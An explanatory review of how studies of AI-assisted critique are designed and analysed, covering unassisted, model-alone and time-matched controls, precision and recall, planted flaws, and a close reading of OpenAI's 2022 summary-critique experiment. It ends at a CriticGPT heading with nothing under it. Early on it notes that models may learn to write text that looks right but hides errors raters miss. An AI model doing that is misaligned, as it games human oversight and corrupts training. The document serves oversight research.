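# Unassisted and time-matched human controls in studies of AI-assisted critique

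## What these studies compare, and why each comparison is needed

AI-assisted critique is a way of checking a language model's writing. A second model, or the same one given a different instruction, comments on possible errors, and a person reads the comments while deciding what is wrong with the text. To test the method, researchers compare reviewers who see the comments with human controls, who work without them. The value of a result depends largely on what the controls had to do and how much time they had.

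People judge the output of language models both to train the models and to find out how good they are. The best-known training method that uses these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between possible answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. RLHF is now only one part of training, since developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Human judgement still matters even where models do the rating, because people help to train and evaluate those AI raters, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025)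 note in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives two examples of tasks people struggle with: finding every bug in a large program and every factual error in a long essay. If raters miss such errors, training rewards the answers that contain them, and a model may learn to write text that looks right but contains errors people regularly overlook. The difficulty grows as models improve, because each new generation produces longer and more complex outputs, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026).

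Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as the problem of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The difference matters for the experiments because a critic that only saved reviewers time would help with the first problem, but to help with the second, it has to point out flaws that reviewers would have missed however long they looked.

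A *critique* here is a written statement that points out a specific flaw in an answer, and a *critic* is a language model prompted or trained to write critiques. The case for critics rests on the assumption, made in OpenAI's study of summaries, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), that a flaw is easier to verify than to find. A reviewer who would never have noticed an error may be able to confirm it in seconds once it is pointed out. But critics also make mistakes, and a reviewer may accept a mistaken critique.

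### The basic experiment

Suppose someone asks a language model to rewrite a recipe for four people so that it serves ten, which means multiplying every quantity by 2.5. The rewritten recipe is the answer. A reviewer receives it with the original and has to list the errors. The critic receives the same two texts and writes comments, for instance that two eggs should have become five, not four. In the *assisted condition*, the reviewer sees these comments while working and can keep, reword or delete them, or add others. The experimenters then score the final list, most simply by counting the real errors on it.

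These studies also assign reviewers to the conditions at random. Reviewers differ in skill and patience, but with enough of them these differences even out on average, so a difference in scores reflects the help. Running the conditions at the same time is also safest, because reviewers get better with practice.

The score is a proxy for what developers want, which is better training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who built the code critic CriticGPT, say that the ideal test would train one model on assisted judgements and another on unassisted ones and compare the two. That is too expensive, so they assume that reviewers who catch more errors will produce better training data. They acknowledge that this might be false, because critics can remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and a consistent new bias in the ratings could make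 training worse.

### What the helped reviewers are compared with

Suppose the rewritten recipe has four errors and assisted reviewers typically find three. That alone doesn't show that the critic helped, because the reviewers might have found the same three without it. An *unassisted control* measures how many errors reviewers find when they do the same task without model-written help. If unassisted reviewers find two on average, the help lets reviewers find about one more.

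The human may still add nothing. If the critic's comments already cover the three errors, a developer who only wanted to find errors could have used the comments directly, without paying a reviewer. To test this, experimenters need a *model-alone condition*, which scores the critic's output with no human in between. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that researchers should test whether an oversight method beats simply deferring to the model.

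Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, name the two standards. Human augmentation means that people do better with AI than without it. Human–AI synergy, which other researchers call complementary performance, means that the combination does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. A combination can achieve augmentation without synergy. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled from many fields, combinations on average did better than the humans alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspect that the shortfall partly reflects how researchers designed the experiments, since few let participants find out whether they had been right. Augmentation is sometimes the right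 standard, for example where the law requires a human decision.

The model-alone condition has a further use when the task is to give a verdict. Experimenters can separate the items on which the model was right from those on which it was wrong, and look at the reviewers' accuracy on each. Shi and colleagues write these two accuracies as

$$q_1 = \Pr(H=1 \mid A=1), \qquad q_0 = \Pr(H=1 \mid A=0),$$

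where $H=1$ means that the human verdict is correct and $A=1$ that the model's is. Overall human accuracy is then $q_1\Pr(A=1) + q_0\Pr(A=0)$. Imagine 100 lines from various recipes, each of which the reviewer has to mark as right or wrong, and a model that marks 80 of them correctly. Unassisted reviewers get 70% of both kinds of line, so they score 70. With help they get 90% of the lines on which the model was right and only 30% of the others, which makes 72 plus 6, or 78. The help has raised their score by eight points. It has also cut the number of model errors they correct from 14 to 6, and they would have done better, with 80, by copying the model. This is *over-reliance*: reviewers accept the model's help when it is wrong and so do worse on those items than they would have done without it. An experiment that reported only the 70 and the 78 would look like a plain success.

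Some studies begin with answers that a person has already checked. Suppose one reviewer, working without help, finds no errors in a recipe, and a second reviewer, who has a critic's comments, finds one. The second reviewer might have found the error without the comments, because people are inconsistent and tired reviewers miss things. A *second-reviewer control* accounts for this by having another person check the same item without help. The critic is credited only with what the assisted second review finds beyond the unassisted one.

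### Four ways of handling time

An AI's comments take time to read and check. If assisted reviewers spend fifteen minutes on a recipe and unassisted reviewers spend ten, an extra error found by the assisted reviewers may come from the extra five minutes. Experimenters have dealt with this in four ways, which do not all measure the same thing.

The simplest design is to let reviewers take as long as they like and record their times, as the 2022 summarization study did. If assistance was assigned at random, the unadjusted difference in scores is still a fair estimate of its overall effect, including any effect from keeping people at the task longer. But that difference doesn't show how much of the gain unassisted reviewers would have matched by working longer.

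Comparing only reviewers who happened to take the same time, or controlling for time in a regression, gives misleading results because the help itself affects how long reviewers take. Suppose careful reviewers take ten minutes without help and fifteen with it, since they check every comment, while hasty reviewers take four minutes without help and ten with it. A comparison at ten minutes would then compare careful reviewers without help to hasty reviewers with it, making the help look worse than it is. If the comments instead sped careful reviewers up to four minutes, a comparison at four minutes would make the help look better than it is, because it would compare careful reviewers with help to hasty reviewers without it.

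Comparing assisted and unassisted reviewers who took the same time means conditioning on a post-treatment variable, one that takes its value after the treatment begins and may depend on it. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) shows that the resulting bias can go in either direction and be of any size. Let $M(1)$ be the minutes a given reviewer would take with assistance and $M(0)$ the minutes the same reviewer would take without it. A comparison at ten minutes is between reviewers with $M(1)=10$ and reviewers with $M(0)=10$. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that, in general, this comparison has no causal meaning unless $M(1)=M(0)$. Also, if assistance helps partly by leading reviewers to work longer, holding time fixed removes that part of the benefit. According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered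 by ML and AI* (2024), what remains is at best the effect that does not run through time.

Similar average times in the two groups are only partly reassuring, because the averages can match even if some people slowed down and others sped up. They are also weak evidence of how people used their time. The assisted reviewers may have spent it on the comments and the unassisted ones on the recipe.

Setting the time limit in advance avoids the problem, because the limit then cannot depend on the help. An unassisted group with the same time limit as the assisted reviewers is a *time-matched control*. The length of the limit also matters. Bowman and colleagues deliberately gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so that they would depend on the model. A gain under such a limit is evidence about people in a hurry, and the same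 people might need no help if they had an hour.

Another option is to cap the number of items analysed per person. Jain and colleagues used only the first few dozen ratings from each participant to control for rating speed. Without a cap, fast workers supply a larger share of the data and their later ratings benefit from more practice. The cap limits both effects, but it is not a time-matched control because it does not equalise the time spent on each item. A two-minute rating and a ten-minute rating still count the same.

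Finally, experimenters can equalise the total human labour, which gives an *effort-matched control*. If an assisted review takes fifteen minutes and an unassisted one takes ten, two assisted reviews take as much labour as three unassisted ones. The three unassisted reviewers could pool their lists of errors, or keep only the errors that at least two of them reported, and the experimenters could then see which group found more. This is probably the most useful comparison for somebody with a fixed budget for reviewers, although the result will depend on how the three combine their work. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) applies the same idea to machines. It compares a new automatic reviewer of papers with an older one that repeats its usual procedure until it has used about as many model calls and generated about as much text, so that any remaining advantage is due to the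 method rather than the added computation.

### Flaws found, false alarms and planted flaws

So far the score has been the number of real errors found. A reviewer could push that number up by reporting every line of the recipe as wrong. Two measures keep the matter straight:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real flaws reported}}{\text{real flaws in the answer}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{real flaws reported}}{\text{all flaws reported}}.$$

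Suppose the unassisted reviewer reports two of the recipe's four errors and nothing else. Recall is 50% and precision is 100%. The assisted reviewer reports six problems, three of which are real errors. Two more are *hallucinated critiques*, reports of flaws that are not there, such as a complaint about a quantity of butter that is correct. The last is a *nitpick*, a report that is true but too minor to matter, in this case that "tablespoon" is spelled out in one line and abbreviated in another. Recall has risen to 75%, but precision has fallen to 50%, or to 67% if the scorer counts the nitpick as a real flaw. If a study counted only the number of reports, the reviewer's output would appear to have tripled with assistance.

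Precision also matters when comparing a human-model team with the model alone. If a model writes ten comments and three identify real errors, its precision is 30%. A reviewer who removes four of the false comments finds no new errors but raises precision to 50%. The team can therefore match the model on recall and beat it on precision, and a study that measures only recall will miss the human's contribution.

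McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tend to catch more bugs but also to include more false claims and nitpicks. They therefore had people rate separately whether a critique was comprehensive, meaning it left out no clear and severe problem, and whether it contained anything false or trivial. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) argues for scoring every criticism for correctness, significance and evidence. Two reviews can earn the same overall mark even though one inflates minor points and the other misses a serious flaw.

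Calculating recall requires knowing how many flaws an answer contains, which nobody knows for ordinary answers. The people who judge the reviewers' reports may be no better at the task than the reviewers. Saunders and colleagues warn that reviewers who see many critiques may accept some invalid ones, and that a sound critique of a poor answer is hard to tell from a misleading critique of a good one. Researchers therefore use a *planted flaw*, an error added to the answer on purpose. If an experimenter changes five eggs to four in a recipe, they know the recipe contains that error and can check whether the reviewer lists it. Planting a flaw also ensures that there is something to find, since many ordinary answers have no serious flaw.

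A small edit makes the right answer even clearer. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) alters a single feature of a research plan, so the original need only be better than the altered version in that one respect. People still have to check the edits, because a change meant as a flaw can turn out to be harmless. Based on a sample checked by trained readers, an estimated 86% of the pairs were valid.

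Planted flaws have two limits. They may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own, as McAleese and colleagues say of the bugs in their study, so a critic that is good at finding them may be worse at finding natural ones. They also measure recall only for planted errors. If a reviewer reports that the oven temperature is wrong and nobody tampered with it, the report could be a false alarm or a real error that the experimenters missed. Somebody has to check the temperature before the report can count for or against precision.

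## Critiques of summaries: what assisted and unassisted reviewers found

CriticGPT and much other work on critics build on the experiment that Saunders and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2022. Their reviewers looked for flaws in topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text. A reviewer might get an article about the Isle of Man Treasury, a question about the Treasury's responsibilities, and a paragraph that tries to answer it. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news.

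The researchers picked long passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (words or pieces of words), or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, because they expected help to make a bigger difference there. They had given up on a task in which reviewers compared two answers, and thought that listing flaws would be the easiest task on which to measure an effect. The results therefore describe a fairly favourable case for showing a benefit from help.

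The critic was a language model trained to imitate about 15,000 critiques of such summaries. OpenAI's contractors had written these critiques, and the reviewers in the experiment came from the same pool. The model also wrote summaries and learned to predict whether a reviewer would find a given critique helpful. Saunders and colleagues call the predicted probability the helpfulness score.

### Six reviewers for each question

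Each question had three answers. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one in good faith and one meant to mislead. The misleading answer had to be clearly wrong but slow to catch. For example, the contractor could contradict a hard-to-find line in the text or leave out an important detail that readers easily overlook. The contractor also recorded the planted flaw as a critique, usually one per answer.

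Each answer went to one reviewer who had the critic's help and one who did not. This made six conditions per question, each with a different reviewer who had not seen the text before. Because both groups reviewed the same answers, a difference between them cannot come from one group having worse summaries.

Reviewers were asked to write as many different critiques as they could think of, and to read only as much of the text as they needed. They had no time limit, and the two groups took similar amounts of time. Reviewers gave each critique a severity, from minor to critical, and a category, such as accuracy (the summary gets something wrong) or coverage (it leaves something out). They also rated the whole answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

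Assisted reviewers also saw up to eight of the model's critiques. The researchers generated these with different amounts of randomness, removed duplicates, sorted them by helpfulness score, highest first, and displayed the scores. Reviewers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

Unassisted reviewers had to type every critique themselves, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the suggestions, the scores beside them and the saved typing. An unassisted reviewer who notices a trivial omission may not bother to write it up, while an assisted reviewer can report it with one click.

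### More critiques and lower ratings

Assisted reviewers reported about 50% more critiques, with an increase for all three kinds of answer. On the model's own summaries, unassisted reviewers reported at least one flaw in 54% of cases and assisted reviewers in 78%. The average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

Most of the assisted reviewers' critiques came from the model. An assisted reviewer copied about as many critiques from the model as an unassisted reviewer wrote in total. With assistance, minor critiques increased the most, but major and critical ones also increased. Complaints about coverage rose more than any other category, while complaints about accuracy rose modestly. Reviewers in an earlier trial also wrote more critiques when they saw more suggestions, averaging 0.74 per answer without help, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight.

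OpenAI said the assisted group found 50% more flaws, but the researchers counted critiques, including any that were false or trivial.

The 54% and 78% figures are ambiguous in the same way. If 80 of every 100 summaries by the model contain a real flaw, the assisted reviewers, who faulted 78, were close to the right number, and the unassisted reviewers, who faulted 54, were too lenient. If only 55 contain one, the assisted reviewers faulted at least 23 sound summaries. Nobody knew the true number, so the figures are consistent with either case.

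The lower ratings do not settle the matter either, because they are not independent of the critiques. A reviewer who has just listed a problem is likely to give a lower rating, and OpenAI's usual rules for collecting critiques required at least one critique whenever the rating was below 7. The ratings were also noisy. In one released sample, an assisted reviewer reported a critical error but still rated the summary 7 out of 7.

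Saunders and colleagues list this lack of ground truth first among their study's limitations. There is no objective procedure for checking topic-based summaries or critiques of them. Reviewers may trust a summary too much or make mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the critiques found with help were unimportant. When two people compared the same pair of critiques, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared a pair of answers. The argument for critics assumes that checking a critique is easier than judging the answer. These figures don't support that assumption, though agreement is only a rough measure of how easy a judgement is.

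### What the planted flaws add

The researchers could check critiques of the misleading summaries against a planted flaw. They asked each summary's writer to read both reviewers' critiques and decide whether any of them covered that flaw. The writer also judged whether each of the other critiques was valid. The table gives the results, with one row added by calculation.

| Misleading summaries only | Without help | With help |
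|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the planted flaw | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |

Help raised the rate at which reviewers found the planted flaw from 27% to 45%, a difference of 18 percentage points. The ranges in the table show one standard error either way, so they are about half as wide as 95% intervals. Treating the two groups as independent gives a standard error for the difference of $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}\approx 7$ points and a 95% interval from about 4 to 32 points. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Saunders and colleagues describe it as finding the intended critiques 50% more often, but their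 percentages give a rise of about two thirds ($45/27\approx 1.67$).

Even with help, reviewers missed 55% of the planted flaws. In the Isle of Man example, the misleading summary didn't mention that the duties it listed were only a small part of a total of almost 50. Neither reviewer noticed this omission, and the assisted reviewer copied a suggestion about the customs division. The model had given that suggestion a helpfulness score of just 0.04.

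Another released sample shows why the number of critiques is a poor guide to whether a reviewer found the planted flaw. The question asked for the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and its Ministry of Internal Affairs. To mislead readers, the writer replaced "police service" with "judges" in one sentence, so that the ministry appeared to have authority over judges. The unassisted reviewer missed this but reported two omissions, one for each body. The assisted reviewer's only critique, copied from a suggestion, was about the error involving judges. Both rated the summary 5 out of 7.

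The honest version of the same summary also had a flaw, which a different reviewer caught without help. It said that the Prosecutor's Office has a duty to protect ordinary citizens, but the text doesn't list that among the office's duties. The misleading version made the same claim, and neither of its reviewers objected. The samples cannot show how common such cases are, because the researchers drew them only from questions on which every assisted reviewer had used at least one suggestion.

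### More valid critiques, and more invalid ones

Saunders and colleagues used the validity judgements to check whether assisted reviewers let bad suggestions through. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it. This is reassuring about the average quality of a critique. But assisted reviewers wrote more of them, so a similar share of invalid critiques means a larger number. Dividing the valid critiques per summary by the valid share gives the total, and subtracting the valid ones leaves the invalid ones:

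$$\frac{0.96}{0.71}-0.96\approx 0.39, \qquad \frac{0.62}{0.73}-0.62\approx 0.23.$$

The first figure is for assisted reviewers and the second for unassisted ones. If each share is of all the critiques in its group combined, assistance added about half a critique per summary, and roughly a third of the additional critiques were invalid.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how the critiques are used. An invalid critique wastes a little time if somebody checks it before acting on it, but if the critiques or the lower ratings go straight into training, it penalises the model for something that was fine.

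People also raise false alarms without a model's help. The writers judged more than a quarter of the unassisted reviewers' critiques invalid. Crowd workers did worse in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), where they marked errors in short highlights based on longer descriptions. Experts checked a small sample of the marked passages and found no error in slightly over half. Only 24% of the workers had passed the attention checks, so carelessness probably explains part of this. But the researchers also suspected that workers marked information as wrong when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. OpenAI's reviewers could have made the same mistake, since their texts were long and they were told to read no more than they needed. It therefore matters how far assistance raises the false-alarm rate above that of the unassisted control.

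### How far the result reaches

The planted-flaw result is more trustworthy than the validity figures because the writers knew which flaws they had planted. When they judged any other critique, they might have overlooked something in the text. McAleese and colleagues later measured this difference on code and found that raters agreed more often on whether a critique had caught a known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or was comprehensive.

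McAleese and colleagues also found that people tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did. The writers of the misleading summaries may have had a similar bias and undervalued critiques that pointed to something other than the flaw they had planted. Saunders and colleagues do not report that they hid from the writers which critiques came from assisted reviewers, so the writers' expectations could have influenced their judgements.

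A larger gap is that every summary in the check contained a flaw, so the check cannot measure how often help leads a reviewer to reject a sound summary. This matters because the critic always produces a critique. Its input always contains "Yes" after the question of whether there is anything to criticise, so the model describes a flaw even if the answer is perfect. The helpfulness score should warn reviewers about weak suggestions, but the reviewer of the Isle of Man summary used one that scored 0.04. The honest summaries could not fill the gap, because nobody had established that they were free of flaws. Measuring how often help leads to wrong rejections would take a separate test with answers known to be sound.

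The check also doesn't show why assisted reviewers missed so many planted flaws. The eight suggestions may not have mentioned the flaw, or the reviewer may have passed over one that did. A better critic would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. A model-alone condition, scoring the eight suggestions directly against the planted flaw, would have distinguished these cases. The released data include the suggestions, so other researchers could still make this comparison.

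Saunders and colleagues did test the model alone on the related task of telling each misleading summary from its honest counterpart. In one method, the model scored how likely each summary was to have a flaw. In the other, it wrote several critiques of each summary, and the researchers used the highest helpfulness score among them. The direct score was more accurate however many critiques the model wrote. This suggests that the model could sometimes detect a flawed summary without writing a critique that would show a reviewer what was wrong. The researchers say more generally that their approach does not address problems a model cannot put into words.

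The critic's training also limits what the experiment can show. Because the critic was trained to imitate people from the same pool as the reviewers, Saunders and colleagues describe its help as a way of getting their own reviewers to be more careful. They had not used reinforcement learning to improve the critic, and they thought it unlikely to write a critique that no reviewer would have written. The experiment is therefore evidence that a critic can help people make better use of limited attention, but it provides little evidence about flaws that people would miss however long they looked.

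The result is similar in the last row of the table, which covers critiques that were both valid and novel, presumably meaning that the writer of the summary had not thought of them. Assisted reviewers found 0.24 of these per summary and unassisted reviewers found 0.18. The difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08, so there is no clear evidence that assistance helped reviewers find more flaws that the writers had missed.

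Using one pool of people also means that the critic and the judges may share habits. If the contractors tended to treat every missing detail as a flaw, the critic would learn to complain about missing details, and the writers would probably accept the complaints as valid. A later audit in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) found that more than 47% of 1,728 critiques of topic-based summaries in OpenAI's released test data were not constructive. ChatGPT did the classification, and people verified a sample of about 200. A critique can be true without being constructive, so this is not an error rate. But a model that imitates such data may learn to write remarks as vague as "The answer misrepresents the text", a critique from the released samples. A reviewer can check a remark like that only by searching the text for the error, which is the work the critic was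 meant to save.

Finally, the task was easy, since people needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Saunders and colleagues warn that a gain on an easy task might not recur on a harder one. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) similarly call for tests on problems that require expertise, with solutions in which experts have marked the specific errors. They provide five datasets of this kind in fields such as medicine, mathematics and coding. They also object that most oversight studies check only whether a judge reaches the right verdict, even though a judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. The planted-flaw check largely avoided this problem by giving reviewers credit only if they identified the flaw itself.

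## Did the helped reviewers of summaries simply work longer?

The suggestions might have helped only because they made reviewers work longer. Saunders and colleagues set no time limit. They told reviewers to take long enough to cover all possible critiques of an answer at least 90% of the time, but to read no more of the text than they needed. OpenAI paid the reviewers by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

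Under these instructions, each reviewer decides when to stop. Reviewers can't know what they have missed, so someone who has found one omission and thinks the rest of the summary is fine will reasonably conclude that they have covered everything. Eight suggestions might lead that reviewer to go back to the text and check points they had not considered, or might look like a complete list and lead them to stop early.

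### Times from an early trial

The clearest figures come from an earlier trial in the project, which compared reviewers who saw zero, four or eight suggestions. The last column of the table is the average number of critiques divided by the average time.

| Suggestions shown | Minutes | Critiques | Critiques per minute (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Four | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 0.18 |
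| Eight | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 0.21 |

Reviewers with eight suggestions wrote 77% more critiques than unassisted reviewers, and their average time was the same to within a second. The ranges are one standard error either way, so if the groups are independent, the standard error of the difference in time is $\sqrt{0.31^2+0.27^2}\approx 0.41$ minutes. Within two standard errors, eight suggestions could have shortened or lengthened the average review by up to about 50 seconds. Unassisted reviewers wrote one critique every 8.5 minutes, and at that pace the extra 0.57 critiques would have taken them nearly five more minutes. This comparison is rough, because reviewers have to read before writing and later critiques may come faster than the first. But the average times are so close that longer work is a poor explanation for the gain.

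Seeing four suggestions may even have saved reviewers time. They finished 27 seconds sooner on average than reviewers who saw none, a difference of about one standard error.

The number of critiques per minute probably overstates the benefit of help, because copying a suggestion takes one click and the count includes false and trivial critiques. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that recorded time means little unless one also knows how many errors got through. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-written brief. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, but leaves both errors in. Judged by time alone, the second analyst did better. For the summaries, the best evidence on missed errors is the planted-flaw result from the main experiment, where help raised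 the detection rate from 27% to 45%.

### Adjusting for the number of critiques

In the main experiment, assisted reviewers took slightly longer than unassisted ones, which Saunders and colleagues attribute to the extra writing. Each additional critique was associated with about one more minute, and the difference in time disappeared when they controlled for the number of critiques. On the misleading summaries, assisted reviewers wrote about half a critique more than unassisted ones. By this estimate, assistance added about half a minute to a task that takes up to ten minutes.

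The adjustment is less informative than it seems because the help itself changed the number of critiques, making it a post-treatment variable. Suppose that reading the suggestions adds two minutes to every reviewer's time and leads each to report one more critique. Careful reviewers go from two critiques in nine minutes to three in eleven, and hasty reviewers go from one in five minutes to two in seven. Among reviewers with exactly two critiques, the unassisted ones are careful and took nine minutes, while the assisted ones are hasty and took seven. In the adjusted comparison, help appears to save two minutes, although it added two minutes for everyone.

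A developer who pays for reviewers' time needs the unadjusted difference, which was small.

The figure of one minute per critique is also a correlation. It could arise because summaries with more flaws take longer to write up, or because patient reviewers find more, so it doesn't show that a reviewer who stayed another minute would have found another flaw. In a separate test, Saunders and colleagues highlighted the passages that each suggested critique referred to. This saved reviewers a little under a minute, but they found no more critiques. Apparently they stopped sooner instead of using the spare time to search further. Highlighting the longest strings of words that the critique and the text had in common saved almost as much time.

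The researchers also excluded times of more than an hour, because they thought that these reviewers had probably taken a break or that the timer had failed. That is plausible, and a single 65-minute review among a hundred six-minute ones would raise the average by about 35 seconds. But dropping these times is safe only if help had no influence on who went over the hour. Comparing median times would have limited the effect of long breaks without excluding anyone. Such exclusions are common elsewhere. Montgomery and colleagues found that in 19 of 75 experimental articles in leading political science journals, researchers had dropped cases or analysed only a subset, using criteria that the treatment might have affected.

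### If the unassisted reviewers had kept looking

Assisted and unassisted reviewers spent similar amounts of time, so it is unlikely that the assisted reviewers found more because they worked much longer. But the similar times don't show what the unassisted reviewers would have found if they had been required to continue. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked with the OpenAI team, thought the control for time was not very satisfying.

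There were probably more flaws to find. The texts were very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, which takes six to twelve minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. Since reviewers spent up to about ten minutes on the whole task, many may not have read the full text closely even once. They could easily have skimmed or skipped the single line that a planted flaw contradicted.

A simple model gives an idea of how much longer they would have needed. Lijo borrows it from search theory, which studies how to look for hidden objects, and uses it to describe a person checking an AI's draft. If there is an error to find, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

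$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find the error. Each further minute has the same chance of success as the last, provided the error is still undiscovered. A detection rate of 27% corresponds to $V = 0.31\kappa$ and a rate of 45% to $V = 0.60\kappa$. Unassisted reviewers would therefore have to look about 1.9 times as long to match the assisted ones, or 19 minutes if they had originally spent ten. Moving both rates by one standard error changes the answer to anything from 1.3 to 2.8 times as long.

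The model could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that a reviewer with enough time will find every flaw. If reviewers would never recognise 60% of the planted flaws as flaws, unassisted reviewers could not reach 45% however long they worked, and the critic would be helping in a way that extra time could not. If reviewers instead spend most of their first ten minutes learning the text, they may find flaws much faster afterwards, and a few more minutes could be enough to reach 45%. To find out, the researchers would have had to give some unassisted reviewers a longer session and ask them to use all of it.

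*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) did control time. It asked 194 crowd workers to choose between two answers to a question about a long text, typically a story of about 5,000 words, and gave them all 90 seconds with the text. Some saw only the text, some also saw short extracts from it, and some saw the text, the extracts and an argument for each answer. People had written the arguments and chosen the extracts. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. Because everyone had the same limit, the benefit of the extracts cannot come from a larger time allowance. Workers with extracts also typically finished sooner, after 54 seconds rather than the 69 taken by those with only the text.

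Parrish and colleagues had also tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot. The differences were small, but longer limits helped most when workers had only the text. If the same holds for critiques, a tight limit makes help look more valuable than a looser one would, because it hurts the unassisted control most. Even 120 seconds is very little for a story of that length, so the pilot can't show what an unhurried reader would achieve. In the main experiment, workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. But this compares different people, and slower readers may have needed the extra time to reach the same accuracy.

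Extra time is easiest to rule out when the helped group is both faster and more accurate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) found this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, an experiment in which 66 law students checked whether debt collection cases met a list of legal requirements. Three trained annotators had already examined each case to establish the right answers. Students who saw an AI's recommendations, with citations to the case files, were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Their task was narrower than searching a summary for any flaw, but time and accuracy were both clearly defined. For the summaries, Saunders and colleagues had established right answers only for the planted flaws.

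### The comparison task that the researchers gave up

Before settling on listing flaws as the task, Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques helped a single reviewer compare answers more accurately. They used the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the standard. Assistance made reviewers faster, which it had not clearly done when the task was to write critiques. Critiques written by other people also made reviewers significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be noise. The researchers dropped the comparison task because detecting an effect took much more labelling.

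This outcome is closer to what training needs than the number of critiques is. In the standard form of RLHF, the reward model $r$ learns from people's choices between two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the same input $x$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the predicted probability that a person prefers the first as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

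The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose come out higher. The formula doesn't use the reviewers' critiques, so help that leads a reviewer to notice a missing detail in both answers has no effect on the reward model if the choice stays the same. If help corrects a wrong choice, it stops training from rewarding the worse answer. A critic could therefore add many valid critiques to reviewers' lists without improving this kind of training much.

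Detecting a benefit from model-written critiques would take a great deal of data, so the weak result is not good evidence that they were useless. Two people agreed on about 75% of comparisons. If everyone is equally reliable and makes mistakes independently, each person is right about 85% of the time, since $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.75$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 85% to 88%, an experiment then needs about 2,000 pairs of answers. One assisted reviewer, one unassisted reviewer and the five people who set the standard would each have to judge every pair. That is about 14,000 comparisons, or more than a thousand hours of work at five minutes each.

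The five-person standard also limits what such an experiment could show. Under the same assumptions, a majority of five is right about 97% of the time, but people who read the same long text may all overlook the same error. If a critic helps a reviewer catch an error that the five missed, and the reviewer changes their choice as a result, the new choice counts as a mistake. The experiment could therefore show that one person with help judges about as well as five without it, which would save labour, but not that help lets people judge better than the five together.

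The gain from human-written critiques needs similar caution, because some of it may come from the time a second person had already spent reading the text and looking for flaws. Still, the gain suggests that reviewers could use good critiques to make better choices, and that the quality of the critic was a large part of the problem in 2022. In a separate evaluation, Saunders and colleagues found that people's critiques were helpful substantially more often than their model's.

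Comparisons remain a common way to collect human judgements, and projects differ on whether people may use a model while making them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, three to five people independently judged each pair of answers, and the rules barred them from using language models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* consult language models and search engines but made them responsible for the final choice.

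## CriticGPT: code reviewers alone, the critic alone, and the two together

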